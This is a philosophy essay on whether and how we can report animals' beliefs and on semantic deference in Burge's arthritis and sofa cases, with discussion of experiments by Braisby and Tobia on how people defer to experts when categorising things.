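David Armstrong, whose view Stich discusses, proposes that we report animals' beliefs de re. When we say that a dog believes its master is at the door, we mean that the dog has some concept that picks out its master, another that picks out the door, and a third that applies to roughly the same pairs of things as our word "at". We do not mean that the dog thinks of the man as a master or of the door as a door. Armstrong thinks that the dog's belief also has an exact content, which might take animal psychologists generations to discover.

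Stich first objects that English has no report of this kind. An ordinary de re report lets us replace a name with another name for the same thing, but Armstrong also needs to replace a general term with any other with the same extension. Suppose the people who will audit Jones's class happen to be exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. If Jones believes that the chairman of his department will audit the class, it does not follow in any sense that he believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity. Stich admits that this is a minor problem, since Armstrong could invent a new kind of report that allows such replacements.

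His other objection is that the generations of work would not give us the exact content. Even if psychologists listed every shape, texture and chemical property that makes Fido treat something as a bone, we could not say that Fido believes there is an object in front of him with those properties, because he knows no geometry or chemistry. This is a good objection to hoping for an exact de dicto report. But we could use the list to work out the extension of Fido's own concept, including whether the soy bone falls under it. Similarly, we can ask which ailments Burge's patient would call "arthritis" before we have a word for what they have in common.

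Starzak and Newen reply that a report need not be exact. They hold that we can describe an animal's beliefs closely enough to explain its behaviour, even if its other beliefs are very different from ours. This fits Stich's later view that a belief report requires only a similar belief. The report about the oak explains why the dog is not at the maple, whether or not the dog can tell oaks from maples.

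Jacob Beck, who wrote *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013), accepts that approximate reports are the best we can do, but gives a different reason. He sums up his view in a short article, *Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (Beck 2019). His example is Sarah, a chimpanzee who could choose the right object to finish a sequence of actions. If she saw a person struggling to reach some bananas, she chose a stick and not a key, and if the person was stuck in a cage, she chose the key. The researchers concluded that she had the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge, but others immediately objected that these human concepts might not fit how she saw things. Teaching her a simple language did not settle the question, because people then had to work out what her words meant.

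Beck's explanation starts from how we translate sentences, which is by matching words with words. We can work out what a German means by "Schnee ist weiss" because the same words turn up in other sentences, which German speakers accept or reject in different circumstances. Beck thinks that animal thoughts have parts too, but that none of these parts correspond to our words. He compares these thoughts to the *Mona Lisa*. We can say that it shows a woman smirking slyly, but there are many ways to smirk slyly and the painting shows only one. We could also list the colour of every point on the canvas, but that would tell someone how to copy the picture, not what it depicts. The list of properties Fido looks for in a bone seems to fail as a report of his belief for much the same reason.

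If Beck is right, the dog at the oak may have a definite thought that we cannot state only because our language is unsuited to expressing it. This is a good answer to Davidson, who assumes that a thought without an exact that-clause is not definite. But Beck's evidence that animals think so differently is weaker. He points out that even Sarah never mastered the complex grammar that three-year-old children pick up without effort. She might still have had some concepts that matched single words of ours, such as "key". Starzak and Newen mention that some philosophers think animals do have a language of thought, while others think they use something more like maps.

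Stich concludes that our ordinary idea of belief does not settle whether Fido has any beliefs. A belief normally works with desires and perceptions to produce behaviour, and it is normally a belief that something is the case. Fido's states fit the first part of this description but not the second. If we call them beliefs anyway, Stich says, we cannot readily call them true or false, and it becomes unclear what it would mean for Fido to reason well. If we don't, whether a creature has beliefs will depend on how much it resembles us, and a science of behaviour should not make that distinction.

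### What successful predictions show

If we say the dog believes that the cat went up the oak, we will predict that the dog will wait under the oak and ignore the maple, and we will probably be right. But we would have made the same prediction if we had said that the dog believes the cat went up a tree, or up that tall thing by the fence. To find out which report is closest to the dog's own concept, we would have to see what the dog does in other places. If it behaves the same way at oaks and maples, "oak" in the report only identifies which tree the dog has in mind. If it also barks up telegraph poles after cats, even "tree" may be too narrow.

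A successful prediction may not even show that an animal has a belief. When a predator comes near its nest, the piping plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away, and then flies off. We could predict this well by saying that the bird believes the predator will follow it and wants to protect its young. Plovers can also learn that certain people are harmless. But Starzak and Newen point out that once a plover has identified something as a predator in this situation, it always does the same thing. They think a belief can contribute to many different actions, depending on what else the believer thinks and wants. A man who believes the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. So we need to see how an animal behaves in many situations before we can say that it has beliefs, although we may be able to say this before we know exactly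 what it believes.

We can be sure that Burge's patient has beliefs, but further predictions will not tell us which concept they contain. Someone who gives the arthritis report, and adds that the patient thinks arthritis can occur in a thigh, will predict that he will use the ointment, take the aspirin and call the doctor. Someone who agrees with Crane and Bach that he has the concept of tharthritis will make the same predictions. They disagree about whether his thought should be judged by his own use of the word "arthritis" or by his doctor's, and nothing he has done so far is easier to explain on one view than on the other.

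## What a reaction to expert correction shows

Before the doctor answers, we can't tell from anything Burge's patient does whether he has the concept of arthritis or the concept of tharthritis. His reaction to the answer gives us new evidence, because people who meant different things might react differently. The patient gives up his view at once.

One can take this reaction as evidence that the patient had the public concept all along, or make the stronger claim that he had it because he was willing to let doctors correct him. The stronger claim needs a separate argument, since evidence that someone has something may not be the reason they have it, as when a rash is good evidence that a child has measles.

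### Four replies to the doctor

Burge's patient says, in effect, "I was wrong, so what is it?" This is evidence that he has the public concept, because he treats the doctor's remark as a reason to drop his belief, not merely to rephrase it. *Conceptual Engineering and Semantic Deference* (Pollock 2019) quotes passages in which Burge says that someone who submits to an authority in this way seems willing to have others take his words in the normal sense. He does not usually complain that people have misunderstood him when the verdict goes against him.

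But a patient with a concept of his own might also say "I was wrong." He may be polite, care more about his leg than about a word, or want to talk as doctors do from now on. According to Pollock, philosophers who reject social externalism typically explain deference in roughly this way. On their view, people who defer want to acquire concepts close to those of the experts, which does not show that they already have them. The patient would then be changing concepts in the doctor's office, and saying "I was wrong" because that is the easiest thing to say.

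A different patient might say "I used the wrong word, but I have what I meant". This is evidence that he has a concept of his own, such as tharthritis. He claims that the condition he had in mind is in his thigh and that he only got its name wrong. If so, he should be able to say roughly what the condition includes, and learning that doctors don't call it arthritis should not make him less worried. But he could also be saving face, since getting a word wrong is less embarrassing than being wrong about your own disease. Or he may have worked out what he "meant" only after the doctor spoke.

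A stubborn patient might say "that is what I call arthritis", which is also evidence that he has a concept of his own, especially if he knows how doctors use the word. Burge allows that a person can opt out of his community's conventions for a particular word, and says that others should then stop taking the word in its usual sense when they report his thoughts. But the patient may have opted out only when the doctor annoyed him, in which case his reply shows how he will use the word from now on but doesn't show what he feared the night before.

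A patient who insists on his use of "arthritis" may also be making a claim about English. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, imagine two parents who disagree about whether their son is a geek. He is always playing computer games, which is enough for one parent, but the other objects that he has no interest in programming. Neither parent defers to anyone. They might agree that they use the word differently and leave it there. Or each might insist that their own understanding is the common meaning and expect the other to conform to it. A patient who insists in this second way may give in when someone shows him a dictionary.

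Finally, a patient might say "doctors are mistaken about the disease". This is evidence that he has the public concept, because he can contradict the doctors only if he is talking about the same disease. He would then have an unusual conception of arthritis. But he may be wrong to think he is contradicting them. If he has the concept of tharthritis and assumes that doctors have it too, their definition will seem to him like a bad theory of tharthritis. In *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, Segal doubts that there could be a plausible example of a patient who insists, despite medical dictionaries, that arthritis often occurs outside the joints. The example is easier to believe if the patient can say what doctors have overlooked, for instance that a single process is damaging his wrists and his thigh.

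De Brabanter and Leclercq think that such reactions reveal what a speaker takes to settle the meaning of a word. He may rely on an expert definition, as the patient who says "I was wrong" seems to. He may rely on the nature of the thing itself, which future experts will know better than present ones, and this fits the patient who thinks that doctors are mistaken. He may rely on how people in general use the word, and might then protest that everyone he knows calls a sore thigh arthritis. Or he may rely only on his own understanding. De Brabanter and Leclercq say that one speaker can rely on different things for different words, such as scientists for "water" and everyday usage for "game". So a patient who gives in at once about "arthritis" may be much harder to correct about "sofa".

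### A worked example

We can use a little arithmetic to see how much the patient's reply should change our minds. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose we consider three hypotheses about the concept that he expressed by "arthritis" before the doctor spoke:

- He had the public concept of arthritis.
- He had a wider concept of his own, such as tharthritis.
- He was thinking of whatever doctors call "arthritis".

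We have no reason to prefer any of the three hypotheses, so we give each a probability of 1/3. The patient then says "I was wrong, so what is it?" Suppose that a man with the public concept would say this with probability 0.8, and so would a man who was thinking of whatever doctors call "arthritis". A man with a wider concept of his own would say it with probability 0.4, since he might instead say that he had used the wrong word. We multiply each starting probability by the probability of the reply, then scale the results so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.40 for the public concept, 0.20 for the wider concept and 0.40 for whatever doctors call "arthritis".

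Next we ask the patient whether his belief was false or whether he had only used the wrong word. He says it was false. If the chances of this answer are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the same calculation gives about 0.50, 0.06 and 0.44.

| Hypothesis | At the start | Chance of "I was wrong" | After that reply | Chance of "false" | After both replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public concept | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
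| Own wider concept | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| "Whatever doctors call arthritis" | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.44 |

The two replies make tharthritis seem unlikely only because we assumed that a man with that concept would often have answered differently. If he had the same 0.8 probability of saying "I was wrong" as a man with either of the other concepts, his first reply would have left all three hypotheses at 1/3.

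The second answer may also be weaker evidence than the table suggests. A man with his own concept who said "I was wrong" out of politeness will probably go on being polite, so 0.2 may be too low a probability for his second answer given his first. If we raise it to 0.5, the final probabilities are about 0.46, 0.14 and 0.40. He might also say "false" because he misunderstands the question as being about his sentence. The English sentence "I have arthritis in my thigh" was false when he said it, even if he was thinking about tharthritis. We could avoid this misunderstanding by asking whether what he feared has happened.

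The public concept of arthritis and the concept "whatever doctors call arthritis" are hard to tell apart from a patient's reactions, because a patient with either one will let doctors decide whether he has arthritis. He will therefore respond in much the same way to anything a doctor tells him about the disease. The first reply was equally likely whichever concept he had, and the second was only slightly more likely with one than with the other.

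To separate them, we need to ask about the word itself, for example whether the patient had been thinking about what doctors call things. Burge expects him to deny it. O'Madagain, in *Outsourcing Concepts*, has further objections that don't depend on the patient's answer. Young children can learn from adults that the stove runs on gas before they can identify gas, and they probably lack the concept of meaning they would need to think "whatever adults mean by 'gas'". A patient and his doctor can also consider the same thought, which one accepts and the other rejects. If the patient's thought is about whatever doctors call "arthritis", then the doctor must be thinking about whatever he himself calls "arthritis", which O'Madagain finds absurd. If these objections are good, we were wrong to start this hypothesis at 1/3.

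Suppose doctors agreed next year to use "arthritis" for sore muscles as well. We could also ask the patient whether he would then have had arthritis in his thigh all along. If he has the public concept, he should say no, because only the word would have changed. If he was thinking of whatever doctors call "arthritis", he has some reason to say yes. If he says no, and the chances of that answer on the three hypotheses are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the probabilities of the hypotheses become about 0.73, 0.05 and 0.21.

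But he may have been thinking of whatever doctors call "arthritis" now. Then he would also say no, so the question would not help. We may not need to separate the two hypotheses. On Recanati's account of deferential concepts, for example, someone who means whatever doctors mean by "arthritis" has a belief about arthritis. If that is right, the arthritis report is true on both hypotheses, and the first two answers raised its probability from 0.67 to 0.94.

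### Whether willingness to be corrected fixes the concept

In *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood*, Czarnecki takes Burge to hold that a person has the public concept merely because he is willing to accept the correct usage, however badly he misapplies the word. Czarnecki contrasts this with a view on which the patient had no beliefs about arthritis until the doctor told him what defines it. The patient could say "I was wrong" on either view, but on the first he would be giving up a false belief about arthritis, while on the second he would be acquiring the concept.

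Burge imagines the patient dropping dead when he first voices his fear, before any doctor can correct him. Burge would still say he had been afraid that he had arthritis in his thigh. So neither the correction nor his response to it gave him the concept, though his willingness to accept correction still could have. Just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, the patient may have been willing to accept the correction even though he died before hearing it.

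The patient's counterpart in the imagined community is equally ready to accept correction, since Burge stipulates that the two men have the same dispositions. Czarnecki suggests that a doctor there would say "Let's see" and investigate the complaint. But if a doctor from the actual community told the counterpart that arthritis occurs only in joints, he too would be surprised, give up his view and ask what might be wrong with his thigh. He would be wrong to give it up, because in his community the word does apply to rheumatoid ailments of the thigh. The two men are equally willing to accept the same correction, yet on Burge's view they have different concepts, so willingness to be corrected cannot by itself determine which concept a person has.

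A man's willingness to be corrected might still determine which concept he has, in combination with other facts. Perhaps each man has the concept that his own doctors express by "arthritis", and has it because he is willing to let them correct him. Similarly, two people who obey the instruction "go to the nearest exit" may leave by different doors. Crane would say instead that two men with the same dispositions have the same concept.

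Burge's example of a man who says he drinks "orangutans" for breakfast is a better reason to doubt that willingness to accept correction is enough, even combined with what the experts mean. The man would presumably accept at once that orangutans are apes, just as the patient accepts what his doctor says, yet we would still be reluctant to use the word "orangutan" in reporting what he thinks about his breakfast.

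Czarnecki similarly doubts that being ready to disown his own beliefs gives someone the same concept as the experts. He imagines thinking that arthritis begins with an inflamed windpipe, so when his friend Jill gets a sore throat, he tells her to see a doctor about it. An expert on arthritis would not do this, and Czarnecki concludes that his concept must differ from the expert's. But his conception of arthritis is enough to explain the advice, just as the patient's conception explains why he rubs ointment on his thigh.

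Burge's 1979 wording does not clearly support the view Czarnecki attributes to him. Burge says that a person's willingness to accept an authority's verdict "suggests" how the person wants others to take their words, which sounds like a point about evidence. In another passage that Pollock quotes, Burge says that attributing thoughts to someone rests to a fair degree on their having "a certain responsibility to communal conventions", and not on particular dispositions to behave. This is close to Greenberg's comparison with the rules of chess.

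### The man who doubts that sofas are for sitting on

Even if willingness to be corrected is not sufficient for having the public concept, it might still be necessary. Burge's sofa case, from a 1986 paper, is the best-known reason to doubt that it is necessary.

The man in this case learned the word "sofa" in the normal way, and he knows what people usually say about sofas, including that they are for sitting on. He begins to doubt that they are, and theorizes that they are works of art or religious artefacts. He thinks the usual remarks about sitting hide this use or express a delusion about it. He admits that people have sat on some sofas, but thinks most would collapse under any considerable weight. Burge holds that this man has our concept of a sofa and false beliefs about sofas, while the counterpart whose doubts are correct has a different concept.

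Unlike the arthritis patient, who did not know the definition, this man knows the accepted account and rejects it. A furniture maker who told him what sofas are for would only repeat what he had already heard. He is like the patient who says that doctors are mistaken about the disease. If Burge is right, someone can share a concept with the experts without being ready to accept their explanation of it.

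He might still have to be open to correction by evidence about the objects themselves. Pollock describes him as highly resistant to correction but not immune. He would presumably change his mind if he visited a sofa factory, or sat on fifty sofas without breaking one. His theory is about the objects other people call "sofas", and he would let facts about those objects refute it. If he dismissed every such fact and kept using "sofa" only for things in temples and galleries, it would be much less plausible that he had our concept.

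Segal calls the man Arthur and denies that he ever had the ordinary concept of a sofa. One reason is his test with a seat made purely for sitting on. For another, he asks readers to imagine that Arthur is right. In this scenario, a secret religious order called the Sofaists makes most of the world's sofas as objects of worship. In an Alpine temple disguised as an exclusive health club, believers gather round sofas too delicate to bear any weight. Segal thinks that readers who can imagine this have begun to use "sofa" in an unusually wide sense, because in normal English sofas are by definition for sitting on. He thinks Arthur may be using the word this way too, in which case his concept covers both ordinary sofas and the fragile ones in the temple.

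One could equally conclude that the remark about sitting was never a definition, and that this is why readers can follow the story. The story seems to be about the familiar objects in furniture shops and a surprising purpose they have. It would be much less surprising if "sofa" simply had a wider meaning in it.

In another of Segal's examples, a flatmate teaches Arthur "navid", an invented foreign word that means the same as "sofa". Arthur agrees that all navids are for sitting on but denies that all sofas are. Segal concludes that if Arthur has a concept of a sofa, it is the one he expresses with "navid". But as with Segal's argument about "arthrite", the concepts Arthur expresses with "navid" and "sofa" could still be about the same thing.

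### The case against deference

Cappelen and Deutsch argue in *Reference without Deference* that people can share a concept without deferring to anyone. They do not object to epistemic deference, but they deny that non-experts must defer semantically to experts to use "arthritis" competently.

Cappelen and Deutsch first point out that Burge's original argument did not require deference. His 1979 paper does not contain the word "deference". Burge simply stipulates that "arthritis" has a different meaning in the imagined community, and Cappelen and Deutsch think the argument works just as well with a name, in an example that doesn't involve experts. Suppose Max has heard of a man called Alfred, and knows only that he is a doorman in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had been the one with that name and job, Max would have been thinking about the twin, even though everything in Max would have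 been the same.

Cappelen and Deutsch seem right about the 1979 argument, but in 1986 Burge did describe "a vast, ragged network of interdependence, established by patterns of deference". He said the most competent speakers are roughly those who could persuade other competent speakers about how to use and explain the language.

One of Cappelen and Deutsch's objections is that knowing about a thing is different from knowing about the word for it. Some of the best experts on arthritis may speak only Mandarin, and it is hard to see how they could determine what an English word means. A linguist may know the history and grammar of the word "arthritis" while being as confused about the disease as Burge's patient. Being a doctor who speaks English is not enough either. A world authority on arthritis who learned English late might wrongly think that the English word also covers ailments outside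 the joints, and she would have no special right to decide what it means. If we say that the relevant experts are those who use the word correctly, we can no longer explain correct use by what the experts do.

A disagreement between Lynne Rudder Baker and Richard Swinburne shows how tempting it is to rely on experts here. In a book about mind and body, Swinburne defined an "informative designator" as a term such that anyone who knows what it means knows necessary and sufficient conditions for something to be the thing in question. By knowing these conditions he means being able to recognise, in good circumstances, where the term applies, and to draw simple inferences from this. Baker (2014), in *Swinburne on Substance Dualism*, objected that she knows how to use the word "arthritis" but does not know necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it. Swinburne (2014), in *Response to Reviewers*,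 answered that a group of experts determines the meaning of a technical term, so "arthritis" is an informative designator if and only if the experts know the conditions.

Baker's example seems right. Most people who talk about arthritis could not define it and would learn something if a doctor did, so accepting a doctor's correction does not show that someone was unable to use the word. Swinburne's answer does not fit his own definition very well. The definition requires anyone who knows how to use the word to know the conditions, but Baker says she knows how to use it without knowing them. Swinburne has to deny that she knows how to use it, or let the experts' knowledge count in place of hers. He says that words have a correct use in a language, and that a word normally stands for the same thing whoever uses it. He does not say that Baker must be willing to accept correction, so someone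 can accept these claims about words and still agree with Cappelen and Deutsch that she does not need to defer.

Cappelen and Deutsch's other objections follow a pattern that they take from Kripke. He argued that people can use the name "Gödel" to refer to the logician Kurt Gödel even if they know very little about him or believe false things about him. Cappelen and Deutsch argue that people can also be ignorant or mistaken about experts and deference:

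- Someone may want to defer to experts on arthritis but believe that these are religious gurus and not doctors. He defers to the wrong people, yet he still uses "arthritis" to talk about arthritis.
- Someone may identify the experts correctly but be wrong about what deferring to them involves. He may think that he has to endorse everything they say, or only that he has to give it some minimal credence, or that it is enough to say "yes" when they speak.
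- There may be no experts. Nobody is an expert on being tall, but people talk about tall things without difficulty. One of the two philosophers was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation. If it had crashed, people could still have used the word "quotation".
- Someone may know who the experts are and what deference is, and refuse to defer because he thinks that experts help to maintain an unjust society.

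They raise similar objections to the milder view that speakers must intend to use a word as others do. An anarchist hears from his neighbour that the neighbour's newborn, Alpha, often wakes up at night. He announces that he defers to nobody and will mean what he likes by the name. When he then complains that Alpha makes too much noise, he is still obviously complaining about the neighbour's baby.

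Cappelen and Deutsch also deny that deference would be enough. They say that if Bob means cat by "dog", Max cannot make his own word "dog" mean cat just by wanting it to mean what Bob means, even if Bob knows more about animals. This case is less clear than their others. On Davidson's view, Max could succeed if his listener could reasonably work out what he was doing.

The best reply uses Burge's idea of responsibility instead of treating deference as a belief or a wish. Someone who learns a word from other people and keeps using it with them is answerable to the common standard unless he opts out. The man who trusts gurus has not opted out, because he thinks the gurus know about the disease that everyone calls "arthritis". De Brabanter and Leclercq point out that people often consult a parent or a dictionary about a word, but only because they assume that the parent or dictionary relies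 on the right source. The man may be treating his guru in the same way. Someone with a false theory of deference can also be answerable, just as someone with a false theory of promising can make a promise. The man who thinks that experts serve an unjust society rejects their authority without giving the word "arthritis" any other use.

Cappelen and Deutsch consider a related reply, that a person's actions show whether he defers, whatever he says. They answer that if we tell the anarchist which actions count as deferring, he will avoid them and find some other way to manage. This answer works against any short list of actions, but it fails if he avoids every action that counts as deferring. Suppose he sees a baby in a pram, and his neighbour tells him that it is Alpha's cousin, not Alpha. If he replies that he will call this baby Alpha, and always does, he has given the name to the cousin.

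Cappelen and Deutsch can accept this. They allow that an intention to rename something might change what a speaker's word refers to, and deny only that he must intend to keep its reference the same. The two sides are then fairly close, since both think that ordinary speakers use public words with their public meanings by default. If so, the arthritis patient did not need to be willing to accept correction for his word to have its public meaning, but his reply is still a sign that he had not opted out of that meaning.

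None of this will persuade someone who thinks the patient had a concept of his own. Cappelen and Deutsch say their chapter is not for people who reject Kripke's view of reference. Segal or Crane could say that the man who trusts gurus also has his own concept, and that we report his beliefs with the word "arthritis" only for convenience.

### Refusing correction in order to change a concept

Some people refuse correction because they want to change the concept. Pollock's main example is the campaign to extend the concept of marriage, which once applied only to a man and a woman, to same-sex couples. Suppose a woman adopts the broader concept because she believes the narrower one treats gay people as lesser citizens. If an expert on English tells her that "marriage" does not apply to two women, she may agree that people use the word this way but say that they ought to use it differently. Pollock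 thinks she should resist even the campaigner who taught her the concept if he tells her that she has misunderstood it but gives her no moral reason to change. Pollock concludes that she does not defer semantically, at least about who can marry.

One could object that everyone defers to some degree, and that the campaigner is only harder to persuade than most people. Pollock replies that we should ask what kind of evidence would persuade her. Someone who defers may resist a correction because he suspects that the dictionary is out of date or that the supposed expert does not know the language well, but better evidence about the common standard would change his mind. The campaigner already accepts that evidence and does not think it gives her a reason to change.

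If the patient in the arthritis case rejects the doctor's correction, we could find out what kind of refusal this is by showing him three medical dictionaries. If he gives in, he only doubted that the doctor was right about the word. If he says that the dictionaries are wrong about the disease, we can ask what discovery about inflamed joints and muscles would change his mind. If he says that neither dictionaries nor discoveries matter, because this is how he has decided to use the word, he has opted out.

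Pollock assumes that the campaigners have developed a new concept and can also have the old one. On this assumption, the woman's refusal shows that she is not using the concept that "marriage" then expressed in her community. She shares her concept with the other campaigners and hopes that everyone will adopt it, so it is not private like the patient's tharthritis. Pollock also notes that people can adopt the new usage for the wrong reasons. You might get someone to use the broader concept by paying him a lot of money, but this would do little to change his attitudes. His reaction to being corrected would then be a poor guide to what he thinks, as a very polite patient's would be.

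A campaigner could instead say that marriage was never limited to a man and a woman, and that people who thought so had misunderstood it. Pollock mentions Sally Haslanger's suggestion that such projects can reveal the nature of concepts we already have. This campaigner is more like the man with the theory about sofas, who uses the public concept and disputes the accepted account of it. She and Pollock's campaigner might reject the same correction in the same words. To find out which concept each of them has, we would have to ask them whether people who used the word in the old way were wrong about marriage, or were right about something the campaigner wants to replace.

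## Experiments on deference and on how far concepts differ

Philosophers usually rely on imagination to decide how people would describe the arthritis patient, or how he would answer his doctor. Psychologists have put related questions to large numbers of people, mostly about foods, liquids and animals. Some measured how readily people let experts decide what to call a thing, and others measured how differently people think about things they all call by the same word.

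### Asking an expert

In 1990 the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people about objects that seemed halfway between two categories, such as an oak and a maple. Participants could say that they would ask an expert, that you could call the object whichever you wanted, or that they could tell which it was if they had more time. *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds* (Braisby, 2003) reports that for natural kinds, such as trees, 75% chose to ask an expert. For artefacts, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63% chose "call it whichever you want".

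Most of them apparently thought that somebody could find out what the tree was, but that there was nothing to find out about the boat. This fits De Brabanter and Leclercq's suggestion that the same speaker can rely on different things for different words. It also counts against the idea that people use every word to mean whatever experts mean by it.

The 75% figure is weaker evidence of semantic deference than it looks. Braisby points out that someone can ask for an expert's opinion and then ignore it. A person with her own concept of an oak might also want a botanist to examine the tree, just as Burge's patient might want an X-ray of his thigh even if he had the concept of tharthritis.

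### Biologists and shoppers

Braisby (2001), in *Deference in Categorisation*, tested whether people accept an expert's answer. He wanted to test psychological essentialism, the theory that people believe each natural kind has a hidden essence, such as its genes, that makes its members what they are. If the theory is right, people should defer to those who know about genes.

His participants were psychology students at the Open University in Britain. They imagined buying an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken and learning from the packaging that it was genetically modified, although it looked, felt, smelled and tasted normal. In some versions, about half of its genes came from the same broad kind of food (other fruit, for the apple), and in others from outside that kind. The students then had to say whether it was an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken.

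One group of 68 students heard nobody else's opinion. Another 90 read that most biologists thought the food was, or was not, what it seemed to be. A third group of 62 read the same opinions attributed to most shoppers. Students in the last two groups judged each food twice, once with each opinion. The table gives the percentage of answers that the food was still an apple, potato, salmon or chicken.

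| Change to the food | No opinion | Biologists said yes | Biologists said no | Shoppers said yes | Shoppers said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified | 96.0 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Half its genes from the same broad kind | 57.0 | 85.8 | 23.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| Half its genes from another broad kind | 52.5 | 62.9 | 27.3 | 44.3 | 31.2 |

The biologists' opinions had a large effect on students' answers. Almost every student who heard no opinion thought that a genetically modified apple was still an apple, but only about a quarter of answers were "yes" when students heard that biologists had denied it. Averaged over the three rows, "yes" was 54 percentage points more common after the biologists said yes than after they said no.

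People may let experts decide what counts as an apple less than half the time, even though the biologists' opinion made a difference of 54 points. Shoppers have no special knowledge of genes, yet their opinion made an average difference of 21 points. Some students may have gone along with whoever the story mentioned. They may also have guessed what Braisby was testing, since they saw each story twice with only the opinion changed. If the shoppers' 21 points measure these tendencies, only about 33 of the biologists' 54 points are due to their expertise.

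This subtraction may remove too much, because some people may defer to ordinary usage. Shoppers are ordinary speakers of English, so someone who wants to use "apple" as most people do has a reason to listen to them. One student in Braisby's experiments commented that what matters is how an apple looks and tastes to ordinary people, not how biologists define it. The shoppers are therefore a good control for expertise about genes but a poor one for semantic deference in general.

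Braisby later summed up these results by saying that around half of his participants switched to agree with experts and a quarter switched to agree with non-experts. The 2001 paper gives percentages of answers, not of people, and a still later paper reports that 62% of participants consistently followed the biologists. On any of these figures, many people did not follow the experts. Another student was happy for biologists to say that something was a fruit, but not that it wasn't.

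### Salt, soap and hidden triangles

In 2003 Braisby repeated the experiment with vitamin C, salt, water and soap. The stories described a new manufacturing process that changed the substance's chemical formula. Sixty students took part in each of three experiments. Those who read no opinion were evenly divided about whether the product was still water, salt and so on. Students who read that most chemists said yes accepted an average of 3.0 of the four substances, and those who read that most chemists said no accepted 0.4. When the opinions were attributed to shoppers instead, the averages were 1.9 and 1.1. Braisby again subtracted the shoppers' effect from the chemists' and concluded that the chemists' expertise accounted for a switch in about 45% of judgements.

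He also found that 30 of the 60 students followed the chemists in all eight stories, six never changed their answers, and one always contradicted the chemists. The other 23 were inconsistent, and nearly all of them followed the chemists about half the time. In the other experiment, only nine of the 60 students always followed the shoppers.

The inconsistent students differed over which substances to leave to the chemists. One might defer about salt but not soap, while another did the reverse. This is a difficulty for the view that words like "salt" belong to a class about which speakers defer. Braisby's explanation is that people sometimes classify a substance by its microscopic structure and sometimes by its appearance and use, depending on how they are looking at it.

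Some of the variation seems to come from differences between people that have little to do with words. In *Categorisation, Deference and Cognitive Style*, Braisby and Hanlon (2010) gave the stories about genetically modified food and biologists to 20 students and 20 local working people. This time 53% always followed the biologists, 35% never did, and 13% were inconsistent. The participants also had to find simple shapes, such as triangles, hidden in complicated drawings. Psychologists call people who do badly on this test field-dependent, because the surroundings seem to influence their perception more. Of the field-dependent participants, 89% always followed the biologists, compared with 23% of the others.

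If people's willingness to defer determined which concept they had, people who are bad at finding hidden triangles would tend to have a different concept of an apple from people who are good at it, which is hard to believe. Greenberg's view fits this result better, because a stubborn person and a compliant one can be responsible to the same standard. Cappelen and Deutsch can also accept it easily, since they think nobody has to defer to use a public word. But Braisby and Hanlon tested only 40 people and call their study exploratory. They also did not include shoppers, so we can't tell whether the field-dependent participants were following experts in particular or would have followed anyone.

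### What a switch can mean

Suppose a student thinks a modified salmon is still a salmon, reads that most biologists deny it, and then says that it isn't. She may have changed her belief about the fish, because she assumes the biologists found something important missing from its genes. She may have changed what she means by "salmon", because she wants to use the word as biologists do. Or she may always have meant by "salmon" whatever biologists mean, and only now learned that this excludes the fish. Her answers would be the same in all three cases, and also if she just wanted to be agreeable.

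Braisby and Hanlon mention an older experiment that shows how people can switch answers without any change in meaning. Mausner and Graham (1970) asked pairs of people to judge the speed of a flickering light. When the experimenters told field-dependent participants that they were wrong and their partners were right, they moved almost all the way to their partners' estimates. They had changed their estimate of how fast the light was flickering, or at least what they said about it, but presumably not what they meant by words for speed.

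Refusing to switch is equally hard to interpret. The student who wrote that biologists do not define the apple we eat may have been relying on how other English speakers use the word. If so, he had a public concept and disagreed with the biologists about who sets its standard. A student with a concept of her own might give the same answers. To tell the two apart, Braisby would have had to ask follow-up questions like those for the arthritis patient, such as whether their first answers had been false.

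The students' task also differed from the case of Burge's patient, who is wrong about something he could look up in any dictionary. The students were judging strange products that even people who heard no opinion often disagreed about. More people might accept a doctor's correction about arthritis than a biologist's opinion about a modified fish, so we can't use Braisby's percentages to estimate how many patients would defer to a doctor.

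### Two standards for one word

A student could even switch without changing either her beliefs or what she means. Tobia, Newman and Knobe argue in *Water is and is not H2O* that people have two standards for belonging to a natural kind, one based on how a thing looks and behaves and the other on its underlying nature. Their main example is Putnam's Twin Earth, a distant planet where the liquid that people call "water" is not H₂O.

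Tobia and colleagues recruited 600 people online and gave each of them a story about water, gold or tigers. In one version, something on Twin Earth looked and behaved like the familiar thing but had a different inner nature. In the other, its appearance and behaviour differed too. Participants given the water story, for example, chose between saying that it was water, that it was not water, and that it was water in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, not truly water at all. The researchers analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks.

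When the liquid seemed just like water, 54% chose the answer with two senses, 25% said that it was not water, and 21% said that it was. The two-sense answer was also the most popular for gold and tigers. When the liquid did not resemble water, only 15% chose the two-sense answer and 81% said that it was not water, which suggests that people did not choose the two-sense answer just because it sounds thoughtful. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the answer separately. On average, those who read about a lookalike agreed mildly with both halves, rating them 4.7 and 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

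Participants' answers also depended on the setting of the question. They were less willing to call the liquid water when a university had to supply water for a science test than when a town had banned unapproved pools of water. The same pattern appeared with a more realistic story about genetically modified salmon, both among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

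In Braisby's experiments, the word "biologists" may have led students to apply the scientific standard. A student who said "it isn't a salmon" might still have agreed that it counted as salmon for dinner. But this can't be the whole explanation. Students also said "no" more often after shoppers had said no, and a reference to shoppers wouldn't prompt anyone to think about genes. When half of an apple's genes came from other fruit, students who read that biologists accepted it as an apple said "yes" more often than those who heard no opinion, although the reference to biologists should have drawn attention to its genes too.

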